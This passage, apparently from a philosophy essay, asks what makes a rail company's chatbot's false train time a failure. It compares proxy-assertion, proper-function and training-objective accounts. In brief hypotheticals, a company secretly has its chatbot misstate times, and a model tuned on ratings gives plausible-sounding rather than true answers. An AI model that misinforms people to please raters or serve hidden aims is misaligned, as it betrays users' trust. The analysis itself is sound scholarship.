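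The view also seems to avoid disputes about machine minds. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds, and so they cannot perform speech acts. Even if this is true, the rail company can perform them. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that something can assert only if those it deals with can sanction it. They deny that current models qualify, but accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions. A company has a reputation to lose, so the proxy view applies the norm to a party that criticism can harm.

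Some versions require more of the chatbot. Green and Michel credit RobotCop with beliefs, and Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, holds that a proxy must be an agent that can act intentionally. On this view, a dog cannot be its owner's proxy. The owner is responsible for the damage the dog does because he owns it, not because he acted through it. If chatbots are not agents, the rail company might be in the same position as the dog's owner. It would owe the passenger something for her missed train, but it would not have told her anything false.

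Someone can argue that a company speaks through its chatbot without calling the chatbot a "proxy". Banknotes are not agents, yet their function as money depends on people accepting them. A departure board is not an agent either, but passengers and rail companies treat what it displays as what the company is telling them. If users and the company treat a chatbot's answers the same way, then the company speaks through those answers, whether or not the chatbot is an agent.

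### Can a company assert what nobody in it has considered?

Nickel's example of original machine content is a set of driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, more than 110 steps long, that perhaps no human had ever considered. Chatbots constantly produce original content too. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that they continually generate speech their developers would probably disagree with, although training encourages some kinds of output and discourages others. Developers who train a chatbot to avoid some statements do not necessarily endorse the others it makes.

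Ludwig's account of press officers who choose their own words does not help the passenger much. He thinks a principal asserts only what it intended to convey, or what follows straightforwardly from that. When Marie Harf of the US State Department said "I think there's a few stages here" about defeating Islamic State, the administration asserted that it had a plan in stages, not that Harf thought so. Principals may disown whatever goes beyond the authority they gave, and details more specific than anything they had in mind. Nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to its press secretary Sean Spicer's remark that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons. By this test the rail company could disown "23:40", because it meant passengers to learn the right time, and the wrong time doesn't follow from that. But a passenger who asks for a train time needs the exact time, which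 is the kind of detail this test lets the company disown.

The best reply is that a company can authorise its chatbot's statements in general and in advance. In a note, Ludwig allows that a group can give its spokesperson the power to commit it to things it never intended, much as a general power of attorney does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related legal distinction between actual authority, which the principal confers on the agent, and ostensible authority. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct represent to a third party that the agent may act for it, and the third party reasonably relies on this. A rail company that puts a chatbot on its website under "Ask us about train times" has made such a representation, whatever its private instructions were.

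Nickel worried that an airline whose automated ticket seller had missed a recent price rise could say that the resulting agreements do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions. (Air Canada later tried to disown its chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.) General authorisation also answers this worry, because an airline that gave the system general authority to sell tickets is bound even if it had no view about each price. The airline can honour a mistaken price by selling at it, but the rail company cannot make a train time of "23:40" true without holding the train. The rail company instead accepts in advance that it must answer for the statement if it is false.

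Such authority has limits. If a passenger describes a rash and the rail chatbot names a disease, it would be strange to say the rail company has diagnosed her. A question about the station lift surely falls within the chatbot's remit, and one about taxis at the destination may or may not. Ludwig accepts this vagueness for human spokespersons and notes that principals find it useful because it lets them edit the record afterwards.

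### Developers, deployers and users

Green and Michel take Nickel to mean that machines speak for the engineers who designed them, but Nickel's text suggests that they speak for whoever deploys them. Arora, who has refined the proxy view, allows that a machine may speak for its designers, its deployers or both. This flexibility is sensible, but it means we must decide case by case whom a machine speaks for.

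In the rail case, Ludwig's conditions favour treating the deployer as the speaker. The rail company presented the chatbot to passengers as its own enquiry service. The firm that trained the underlying model presented nothing to passengers, who may not know it exists. Adding intermediaries need not change this. Garcia-Godinez points out that a proxy can have authority to appoint further proxies, as when a trade union authorises its steward to authorise a consulting company to run surveys. If the rail company hires a contractor, and the contractor rents a model, the answers still go out in the rail company's name. The developer shaped the answers heavily, but that does not make it the speaker, just as writing a speech for someone else does not make the speechwriter the speaker.

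Users also shape answers. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the complaint held the company responsible for its chatbot's words, while the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible. That suggestion is hard to accept as an account of who is speaking when only the user reads the replies, because she is the audience. She becomes a principal when she passes the words on. If the passenger has the chatbot write a message telling a friend about the 23:40 train and sends it under her own name, the company has told her something false and she has told her friend the same thing. Her instructions can also make a reply assert nothing, as when she asks for a story.

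In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne object that conversations with general-purpose chatbots usually have no clear principal. They cite Freiman's observation that algorithms generate the outputs without direct human involvement. That cannot be the whole reason, since it is also true of the rail chatbot. Their comparison with RobotCop offers a better explanation, because the police department gives blanket endorsement to whatever the robot tells drivers, while no one has necessarily endorsed everything a general-purpose chatbot produces. If the passenger had asked a general-purpose chatbot and received the same "23:40", she might have had nobody to complain to. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that defenders of the view may regard its narrow scope as an advantage.

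Open models, which anyone can download and run, show this limit more clearly. Suppose a hobbyist tunes one on old timetables, publishes it and disappears, and a traveller runs it on her own laptop and gets the wrong time for the last train. The hobbyist may have asserted that the model was reliable, and she can blame him for that, but he never told her when the train left. The traveller operates the model, but that hardly means she misinformed herself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that arrangements that trace an AI's obligations to a human sponsor "collapse entirely" where nobody can identify one, and takes this as a reason to give such systems a default legal status of their own. That would give the traveller someone, or something, to hold responsible, but it would mean abandoning the proxy view. If Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, are right that machine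 "assertions" justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them, she should not have relied on the answer. A proxy theorist can accept that nobody asserted the time to her, but if the wrong answer was still a failure, something other than a principal's duty must explain why.

### Mouthpiece or interpreter?

Williams and Bayne take their other objection from Butlin and Viebahn, and it applies even where the principal is obvious. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, but someone free to interpret her principal's position makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks. To do that, she needs understanding, beliefs and a proper relation to the norms of assertion. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy view ignores how much more they do than a loudspeaker, and Arora's account does class talking clocks and thermometers as proxy asserters. If chatbots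 are interpreters, all the doubts about machine minds return. Williams and Bayne prefer to treat chatbots as "proto-asserters", which have some features of asserters in partial form.

The objection bears more on whether chatbots assert than on what grounds the norm. If a talking clock in a station gives the wrong time, the rail company has misinformed people, and the clock's simplicity doesn't excuse the company. A chatbot's sophistication lets it answer many more questions, but doesn't necessarily change who is responsible for the answers.

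A speaker can also act for a principal without reading a script or reporting the principal's views. When someone signs a house sale under a power of attorney, her signature makes it the case that the owner has sold. This kind of effect does not seem to require a mind. A lottery operator promises to pay whoever holds the numbers on the drawn balls, and the balls determine whom it must pay without understanding anything. In the same way, the chatbot's output could determine what the rail company has told a passenger.

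### The speech act responsibility gap

Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, concedes part of the proxy view. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He doubts that the view holds for a hypothetical Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning in its owner's home. It reports that the sun is shining when it isn't. It agrees to turn the oven on at six, and its owner comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians inspect it and find nothing wrong, since making mistakes is part of how it learns. Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but this one is not defective. Löhr concludes that Amazon is responsible for the device but not for most of its particular statements. Yet a false statement wrongs the person who received it, and someone owes her an apology or an excuse. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility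 gap.

Löhr thinks resentment towards the engineer or the company is out of place because no engineer can predict or govern what the assistant will say. That may be right about blame, but commitment by proxy doesn't depend on control. In Ludwig's example, a spokesperson's words commit her principal even while he sleeps and controls nothing. Similarly, Bart cannot predict which flour Lisa will choose. The principal only needs to have given the authority, even if giving it was careless.

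Löhr's examples also depend heavily on the product's manual, in which the company warns buyers not to "expect it to get everything right immediately" and says that the product may take a year to adapt to them. The company has arguably declined to vouch for each answer. The rail company gave no such warning, and its chatbot does not learn from one passenger through mistakes that she has to bear. Löhr is right that, within a conversation, people tell a chatbot it was wrong and expect it to withdraw the claim, without thinking of Amazon. But an apology on the screen does little for a passenger stranded at 23:15, who will want to hear from the company.

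### The rail company as speaker

If the company gave its chatbot general authority to answer questions about trains, then the company told a passenger something false, and this was a failure even though every component worked. A secret order to name late trains, which was a problem for the design view, would make matters worse. The chatbot would still speak for the company, because a private order does not cancel a public authorisation, so the company would have lied.

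Treating the company as the speaker holds it to the same norm as other speakers and removes some earlier puzzles about what that norm requires. The correct answer "23:10" can satisfy a knowledge norm even if chatbots know nothing, because the company knows when its own trains leave. Under a reasonable-belief norm, a stranger who gave the wrong time could plead that the timetable was out of date, but the company could not easily do so if it had rescheduled the train itself. A harder case is one in which the chatbot works out from sensor data that the lift is running and no employee has looked. Whether the company knows this depends on whether a company can know things through its machines.

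The company owes this duty to the passenger who asked. This fits her complaint far better than the design view, on which only the company could object. But the duty now depends on the company presenting the chatbot as speaking for it, which a company can try to disclaim. Suppose the rail company adds small print saying that automated answers do not represent its views, while the banner above still invites passengers to ask the chatbot about train times. If the small print works, "23:40" is no longer the company's assertion and breaks no duty that the company has as a speaker. If it fails, as the idea of ostensible authority suggests it might, it fails because passengers could reasonably take the banner at face value, and the company alone does not decide what they can reasonably take it to mean.

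## Can a chatbot's statements have a proper function that they fail to perform?

Passengers trust the rail company's banner partly because enquiry services have usually given them the right time. Some philosophers think that such a record can set a standard by itself. A heart that stops pumping has failed, although nobody designed it and it doesn't speak for anyone. If a chatbot's answers are like hearts in the relevant respects, the answer "23:40" could be a failure regardless of what the company intended or wrote in its small print.

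### How a heart can fail

We judge whether a heart is malfunctioning by its proper function. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains an item's proper function by its history, and body organs are among her easiest cases.

The heart's proper function is to pump blood, because pumping helps to explain why there are hearts today. A person's heart is copied, through genes, from her ancestors' hearts, and those hearts pumped the blood that kept her ancestors alive long enough to have children. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't a function, because the noise kept nobody alive. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, adds that the trait must have beaten actual competitors, meaning that some ancestors had it, others had something else, and the difference affected survival or reproduction.

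Hearts pump only in suitable, or normal, conditions, such as when they have oxygen. For a mouse's behaviour, normal conditions are roughly those in which earlier mice lived when that behaviour helped them survive. These are not the same as average conditions. Millikan imagines someone tossing every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. The average mouse would then be in a vacuum, but a vacuum would not become the normal setting for Amos's behaviour.

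A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what this one can do. Millikan thinks theories that define a thing's function as whatever it now does or tends to do have trouble explaining how a can opener that opens no cans is a can opener. Success need not be common, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate. An item can also fail when nothing is wrong with it, as a healthy heart does when its owner is drowning.

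All this concerns things with ancestors, whereas a chatbot's answer may be a sentence that nobody has produced before. Millikan explains novel cases with derived functions. A bee may dance in a pattern that no bee in its lineage has danced, because there was never any nectar in that direction. But all dances of its kind follow the same rule, which relates the form of the dance to the direction in which other workers fly, and the new dance gets its function from that rule. Similarly, a chameleon's skin has the general function of matching whatever is underneath, so while the chameleon is on a brown branch, its skin has the function of turning brown. If a chatbot had the general function of giving the time of the last train, then on an evening when that train leaves at 23:10 it would have the function of answering "23:10", even if no earlier version ever gave that answer.

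Derived functions also cover new artifacts. On Millikan's view, the function of a human intention is to bring about what the person intends. A can opener that works on an entirely new principle therefore derives its function from its maker's intention, and it has that function even if it never opens a can.

### Simion and Kelp on what machines ought to do

Simion and Kelp use this tradition to explain how a machine can be trustworthy without goodwill or character. On their account, being trustworthy at a task means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations to do it. They argue that machines have obligations because they have functions, which can be design functions, etiological functions or both.

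Ichikawa quotes the definition of an etiological function from Kelp and Simion's book *Sharing Knowledge*. For a type of item to have such a function, past items of that type must have produced an effect in a system's ancestors, the effect must have benefited them, and the benefit must help explain why the type still exists. Once a heart has the function of pumping, there is a way it should work (beating at a certain rate) and a result it should achieve by working that way in normal conditions. Functioning properly means working in whatever way achieves that result reliably enough.

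A knife's designer meant it to cut, and knives still exist because they cut, so its design function and etiological function usually agree. Simion and Kelp hold that when the norms conflict, the etiological norm overrides the design norm. They argue that reliable fulfilment of a function matters most in anything that has one, and that working as the etiological norm requires achieves this, whereas working as designed may not. They add that designers who discover a more reliable way for a product to work tend to adopt it in later models.

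They apply this rule to the cancer-diagnosis system that misses ordinary tumours. The system meets every norm that comes from its design, but it malfunctions etiologically, because recognising tumours is part of why such systems continue to exist. The version whose designers deliberately made it crash malfunctions for the same reason. We can explain what is wrong without finding a good intention in the design team.

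The argument for the override rule is strongest when an item's design and history share an end and differ only in the means. It is weaker when the ends differ. Suppose a workshop that has made daggers for centuries starts to make blunt letter openers on the same pattern. Earlier blades of that shape sold because they could wound people, but a letter opener that can't wound anyone isn't defective. Simion and Kelp could reply that letter openers are a new kind of thing with their own history. That seems right, but then we have to decide what kind of thing an item is before we know which history applies to it. A chatbot is harder to classify than a tumour detector because it belongs to several histories.

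### Why people go on telling each other things

In *Sharing Knowledge*, Kelp and Simion argue that the function of assertion is to share knowledge. Historically, hearers gained knowledge from what people told them and benefited from it, which helps explain why people still tell each other things.

Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, argues in more detail for a similar claim about true belief. Speakers make assertions because they benefit from influencing what hearers believe. Hearers benefit from being influenced only if they get true information often enough. If they never got any, they would stop believing what people told them, and speakers, including liars, would have no reason to go on making assertions. So true belief in hearers explains why assertion persists.

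Graham points out a limit of this argument in an earlier version by C. A. J. Coady. Coady imagined Martians whose reports turn out false whenever anyone checks them, and concluded that they have no practice of reporting at all. Graham replies that this shows, at best, that some reports must be true, not that most are.

If a chatbot's statements inherit the function of assertion, Kelp and Simion's standard for a good assertion, a disposition to give hearers knowledge, would apply to them. "23:40" was false, so it could not have given the passenger knowledge. The standard doesn't require the chatbot to know anything. Kelp and Simion want speakers to know what they assert because people rarely gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. But a dependable machine could regularly give people knowledge it lacks, as a thermometer does with the temperature.

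Ichikawa doubts that sharing knowledge is assertion's only function. Assertions also build social ties, settle questions, and help people understand one another's point of view and act together. All of these effects plausibly satisfy Kelp and Simion's own definition. Producing true belief plausibly does too, so Graham's proposal adds to theirs rather than competing with it. Kelp and Simion acknowledge in a footnote that they simply assume there is one epistemic function. Whether we choose sharing knowledge or producing true belief makes no difference for "23:40", because a false answer does neither, but it matters for answers that are true by luck.

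### Copies of what?

The theory needs copies, and in the rail case there are at least three candidates for what the company's chatbot copies.

A chatbot's statements might get a proper function by copying sentence forms that already have one. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) uses Millikan's work to argue that the outputs of language models are meaningful. The argument draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning and representation by proper functions. For example, a pattern of activity in a frog's brain represents flies if earlier frogs did well because such activity carried information about flies. Millikan thinks that words and grammatical forms have similar histories. People keep using the indicative, the form of ordinary statements, because it gives hearers true beliefs often enough to benefit everyone. Grindrod argues that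 a model trained on a huge record of these uses picks up the factors that led people to use each expression, so its outputs continue the same lineage. An ant's track that happens to spell a sentence in the sand doesn't continue the lineage, and neither does the output of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one.

Grindrod writes about meaning and derives no norm for statements, but his account is easily extended to one. Suppose a chatbot falsely states, "The last train leaves at 23:40." If that sentence descends from human statements, it has the function of giving a true belief, and it has failed to perform it. The resulting norm would be a truth norm. But indicative sentences have this function everywhere, even in a story, where a false train time is no fault. So the norm must depend on more than the function of the indicative form.

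Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects more generally that teleosemantics loses its force when selection is for linguistic adequacy. The theory became credible by explaining creatures without language, in which selection favoured functions such as feeding and fleeing. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model's own internal states represent trains, but it is less damaging to Grindrod, because the functions he relies on belong to sentences that people used to find food and catch trains long before models existed.

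A second possibility is that the company copies a product. It kept earlier versions of the chatbot, and based the present one on them, because they reduced missed trains. That looks like a textbook etiological function, but the resulting norm is to reduce missed trains, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. A chatbot that always named a time ten minutes too early would do even better. By this standard, "23:00" would have been an excellent answer, even if it made a passenger leave her sister's birthday dinner earlier than she needed to.

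Finally, the company may have copied a practice. It used to employ clerks who told passengers when trains left, and it built the chatbot to do the same work. Graham counts manufacturing as a form of copying, since we make screwdrivers on the model of earlier ones that worked, so a line of descent could plausibly run from the clerks' answers to the chatbot's. If telling exists because it spreads knowledge, the chatbot's answers should do so too. (Rune Nyrup's rival account also starts from practices, but derives obligations from the norms that should govern them.)

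The three norms lead to the same assessment of "23:40" but to different assessments of other answers. In the last column, the chatbot has no access to the timetable and happens to guess the right time.

| What the company copies | What the answer should do | "23:40" | "23:00" | "23:10", by a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence forms | Give a true belief | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Earlier versions of the product | Prevent a missed train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
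| The practice of telling | Give knowledge | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Of the candidates, the practice of telling gives the result closest to what people want from an enquiry desk. A passenger who learned that the correct time she was given had been a guess would feel let down by the service, even though she caught her train. But this candidate also relies on the most contestable assumption, that a machine's outputs belong to a practice people developed for one another.

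### Systems with no history

The first rail chatbot had no earlier versions, so on Simion and Kelp's account it could have a design function but no etiological function of its own as a product. On Millikan's account it could have a derived function, which comes from its makers' intentions. Both functions depend on what the designers intended, so if they built the first version to fill the station bar, the chatbot performed its function when it said "23:40".

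Biological traits raise a parallel problem. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses the complaint that theories based on selection can't assign functions to new traits that develop within one organism's lifetime. Justin Garson and David Papineau have proposed a more general theory that doesn't require reproduction, but Roloff points out that even Garson concedes that Millikan's derived functions might account for such traits. For chatbots, derived functions solve the problem but have a drawback, because they give a new machine whatever purposes its makers had, good or bad.

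The other two histories are more helpful, because a new chatbot still produces old kinds of sentence and may take over a clerk's old job. If its function comes from the practice of telling, it was subject to the practice's standard from its first day in service, just as a new clerk would be. The first version would then have had two functions, and its false answers would have served only one of them.

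A system might also have no history of any kind. Millikan considers a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by cosmic accident. In her view, its heart has no function and nothing in it could be defective, since the creature "falls under no norms". Many people find this hard to accept, and she compares their reaction to mistaking fool's gold for gold. By the same reasoning, a program that appeared on a disk by chance and gave perfect train times would not malfunction when it gave a wrong one. But once people started copying the program because its answers were right, the copies would have a function in the ordinary way.

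### Accuracy, charm and cost

By stipulation, earlier versions in the rail case survived because they reduced missed trains. People may disagree about why a real product survived. A company might have kept its chatbot because the answers were accurate, because customers enjoyed talking to it, or because it cost a tenth as much as the clerks. If cost alone explains its survival, its function is to save money, and it performed that function as well by answering "23:40" as it would have by answering "23:10".

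A defender can answer that cheapness is never the whole explanation. A silent telephone line would have cost even less, but the company wanted something that answered enquiries. This is fair, and Graham's argument supports it, since passengers would give up on a service that never helped them. But the argument shows only that answers must be right often enough to keep passengers coming back, and a charming chatbot might keep them with fewer right answers than a dull one.

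Millikan's account of functions requires selection among actual competitors. Suppose the company tested five versions of the chatbot, all equally accurate, and kept the friendliest. Accuracy made no difference to which version survived, so it doesn't meet Millikan's requirement. Graham requires only that a benefit explain why the thing persists, so on his definition accuracy could still be a function of the chatbot. Millikan and Graham could therefore disagree about whether a false answer from this chatbot is a malfunction, even though both ground functions in history.

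Perhaps the chatbot has all of these functions. Kelp and Simion say that a cup of espresso spilled just after purchase has fulfilled its economic function but not its culinary one. Ichikawa objects that their general definition of a good item then contradicts itself, because it counts the espresso as both good and not good. Calling an item good or bad only relative to a function would avoid the contradiction. Kelp and Simion already treat trustworthiness this way, and accept that a video recommender can be trustworthy at keeping people watching while it promotes conspiracy theories. But "23:40" is then bad relative to informing passengers and good relative to cutting costs, and the product's history doesn't explain why the passenger may insist on the first function.

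Millikan thinks that speakers and hearers mostly want the same thing. A traveller being collected from the airport by a friend, for example, has no reason to give the wrong arrival time. Graham suspects that interests diverge more often. He thinks speakers stay honest because hearers check what they hear, liars lose their reputations, and people enforce social norms of truth-telling. He argues that assertion has its function partly because of these norms. If he is right, the function can't be the original source of every norm on assertion, because some norms had to be in force for assertion to keep its function.

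### Wrong answers from a chatbot in working order

On the historical account, the rail chatbot could have malfunctioned even though nothing in it broke, because a system can work as built without working as it should. Whether it did depends on why its answer was false.

The engineers may have tuned the chatbot so heavily on passengers' ratings that it now gives whatever time sounds plausible, which does not reliably inform anyone. If informing passengers is the chatbot's etiological function, it malfunctions in the same way as the tumour detector, even though every component meets its specification.

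Alternatively, the chatbot may faithfully copy times from a timetable that the company forgot to update after moving the train. Earlier versions were useful when the timetable was correct, so a correct timetable is one of the normal conditions. In this case the chatbot works as it should, like the healthy heart in the drowning swimmer, but its answer still fails to do what such answers are for.

A third possibility is that the timetable was correct and the chatbot, which is right 999 times in a thousand, got this answer wrong. Simion and Kelp require only a way of working that succeeds reliably enough, so the chatbot need not have malfunctioned, even though its answer failed to perform its function.

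Whichever account is true, the false answer fails to perform its function, as a thermometer's wrong reading does. Tree rings can't fail in this way, because informing botanists isn't why they exist. Whether the chatbot is also defective is a separate question, which usually takes an engineer to answer.

### Does a function create an obligation?

Choi argues in *The Trustworthiness of AI* that Simion and Kelp are not entitled to speak of obligations, as they do, in addition to failures. He imagines a human being whom a bioengineer designed to navigate vehicles, with a mind set on doing so, and who has survived because of her skill at it. Choi argues that she still has no obligation to navigate, and he thinks the software in a car's navigation system is in a similar position.

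He then looks for an argument that would let Simion and Kelp derive obligations from functions. If the software has a positive attitude towards navigating well, it would be rational for it to do so, but not necessarily obligatory. One might borrow Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and add that a navigation system survives only by navigating. If it must protect its existence because it ought to benefit people, and it ought to benefit them because they programmed it to, the argument assumes that design creates obligations. If it must protect its existence because it is valuable in itself, it has no need to function so long as it would survive anyway. A virtue ethicist might say that a machine lives well by exercising its central capacity, but Simion and Kelp can't say this, because they reject accounts of trustworthiness that require machines to have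 virtues.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that Choi has misdescribed the obligation, which is only that a navigation system guide people correctly when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. A system that nobody installs in a car never guides anyone, but it violates nothing, because it is not in normal conditions. A system installed in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but isn't functioning, so it violates nothing either.

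This corrects the account of what the obligation requires, but Choi asked why there is an obligation at all. If his engineered navigator is in a moving car with a good map and misreads it, she has navigated poorly. It doesn't follow from her origins that she owed anyone good directions. If she did, it is more likely because she had agreed to guide the driver.

Millikan's remarks favour Choi. She chose "proper" for its Latin root, *proprius*, meaning one's own, and says she did not intend it to be prescriptive or evaluative. For her, proper functions are normative only in that they provide a measure from which things can depart. Kelp and Simion could accept this and use "obligation" just to mean a fact about how something should work. Choi's objection would then no longer apply, since few people deny that a heart should pump in that sense. But Kelp and Simion would have shown only that "23:40"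 fell short of a standard.

Kelp and Simion also argue that because norms apply to a machine, its users are entitled to expect it to perform well, not merely to predict that it will. They contrast this with Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers can predict that he will bring some tomorrow, but they can't feel betrayed if he doesn't, since no norm requires it of him. However, Kelp and Simion's opening example, the heart, suggests that a norm can apply to something without giving anyone this entitlement. A patient can be right that her heart should have kept a steady rhythm without having any complaint against it.

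### Functions without ancestors

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes to define an AI system's function by people's present purposes instead of the system's history. A system has a "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would therefore have the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

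The paper is mainly about what a model's internal parts represent. It proposes that a part gets its function from its contribution to the whole system's purpose, so the part can have a function that engineers neither intended nor know about, as is often the case. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates resistant to fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. The paper argues that functions should depend on present purposes rather than history, because researchers who study a model's internal workings want to know how it performs the tasks people now use it for.

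Applied to statements, the proposal handles some cases better than accounts based on design or history do. The first rail chatbot has the function of informing passengers as soon as they use it for that. The program that engineers built to invent timetables for a game also has this function once travellers consult it, even before there is a second version.

But the definition joins designers, deployers and users with an "or", and they can want different things. If the rail company deploys the chatbot to fill the station bar and passengers use it to catch trains, it has both functions, and "23:40" fulfils only one of them. A single user's purpose also seems to be enough. If a teenager uses the chatbot to get silly times to read out to friends, it has the function of producing silly times, and a correct answer is a failure of some kind. This may not matter for internal representations, because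 a researcher can pick the task she wants to explain. But someone with a complaint needs a reason why her purpose counts against the company's, and the definition doesn't provide one because it doesn't rank purposes.

### If the company keeps lying

When a company with an honest record secretly orders its chatbot to name late trains, the chatbot's history is a better guide to its function than the company's present purposes. Earlier versions survived because they prevented missed trains, and under Simion and Kelp's rule, that function overrides the new design. The answer "23:40" is therefore a failure, even though it is exactly what the company ordered.

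The protection may not last. Suppose the lying version brings customers into the bar, the company keeps it for that reason, and ten more versions follow. The benefit that explains why the newest version exists is then the bar's revenue. Graham says that if we went on making screwdrivers for some other reason, their function would eventually change, and the same should hold for chatbots. A company could then free its chatbot from the norm by profiting from the chatbot's violations for long enough.

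It would find the practice of telling much harder to change. Passengers believe the lying chatbot only because enquiry services have mostly told them the truth, so the lie depends on the practice keeping its function. This is a good reason to locate the relevant function in the practice rather than the product.

Even there, the account works better for grading answers than for determining who should have done what. Kelp and Simion justify imposing a knowledge rule on speakers on the ground that it makes assertion more reliable, but Ichikawa shows that the same reason supports many other rules. One would forbid telling people what they already know. Another would require anyone who knows something to tell those who don't. Under that rule, the rail company should have told every passenger about the 23:10 departure before anyone asked, which nobody thinks it owed them. To show that it owed the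 right time to the passenger who did ask, one would have to appeal to something besides the usefulness of telling, such as the fact that she asked or that the company invited the question.

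## Does training give a model a norm or only a target?

Before the rail company's chatbot answered any passengers, a training procedure scored a vast number of the underlying model's outputs and adjusted the model after each round of scores. The training objective is the quantity that the procedure raises or lowers. It looks like a promising source of norms because it already ranks outputs as better or worse within the process that gave the model its abilities. If the objective sets the standard, nobody has to discover what the company privately intended or why earlier versions of the product survived.

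One difficulty is that a chatbot has usually gone through several stages of training, each with its own objective, so the same sentence can be a success by one objective and an error by another.

### What counts as an error at each stage

The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous collection of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how it works. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and estimates how probable each possible next token is. The procedure compares this estimate with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable in that context. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

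L(q) = E[−log q(x)], where x is a text drawn from p

Here p is the distribution the training texts come from, q(x) is the probability the model gives to text x, and E is the average over such texts. At each point in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a training text reads "The last train leaves at 23:10", and treat the time as one token. The loss at that point is about 0.69 if the model gave "23:10" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth.

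This formula measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. If the text comes from an old timetable and reads "23:40", the model does worse the more probability it gives to the correct, updated time. Some researchers define false outputs this way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's mathematical framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then "hallucinates" exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true.

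One might hope that better data would solve the problem, since predicting texts that contain only truths sounds much like telling the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it is not the same. They imagine a test in which the model has to sort valid statements from errors, half of each. Any model can take this test if we treat it as accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then show that

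error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 incorrect dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Pre-training tends to make δ small because, as long as the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the loss.

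So a model that would often fail the test will also often generate errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every training text was true. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it has a very high loss. A norm against falsehood would rank that model above one that writes fluently and sometimes errs, but the pre-training objective ranks it lower.

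In the next stage, engineers often have people compare or rate replies, then adjust the model to produce replies that score well, usually with the help of a second model that predicts the ratings. An error at this stage is a reply that people like less than an alternative. Raters who know the timetable will mark down "23:40", but others may well prefer it to an honest "I'm not sure".

Engineers can also reward answers that pass a program's check, such as a comparison with an answer key. This comes closest to a truth norm, but an error is still defined as a mismatch with the key. If the company's key contains the old timetable, the correct answer, "23:10", is marked as an error. A lucky guess also earns the full reward, although it would break a knowledge norm.

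### Training as selection

A measure used to adjust a model does not obviously become a standard for the model's outputs, but *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives a reason to think it can. Butlin argues that learning from feedback can create functions, much as natural selection gave the heart its function. A system's features determine how it turns inputs from its environment into outputs, and feedback on those outputs determines which features persist and which change. On this account, a feature that persists because of some effect has the function of producing that effect.

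One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned each picture a probability for every category, and an algorithm then adjusted its connections to favour the correct label. Connections that led from pictures of pandas to the label "panda" tended to survive. If the trained program labels a panda as a bear, it has therefore failed to do what those connections are for. A glacier also interacts with its surroundings, but it has no such history and there is nothing it is supposed to do.

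This account applies to the first rail chatbot, which had no earlier versions but had been trained. Its features would have had functions from its first day in service.

Still, some things persist because of their effects without having a function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not what the leak is for. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who avoids such cases by restricting functions to those created by particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build up complex adaptations and enable systems to produce results reliably. Butlin adds that learning always originates in natural selection or in design, so forms of learning themselves have functions, whereas the leak has no such background.

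If Butlin is right, features of the rail chatbot's model that survived pre-training have the function of predicting text, and those that survived tuning have the function of earning good ratings. But passengers may have rated replies highly because they were true. In that case, some features survived because they tracked the timetable, and their function concerns trains as well as ratings.

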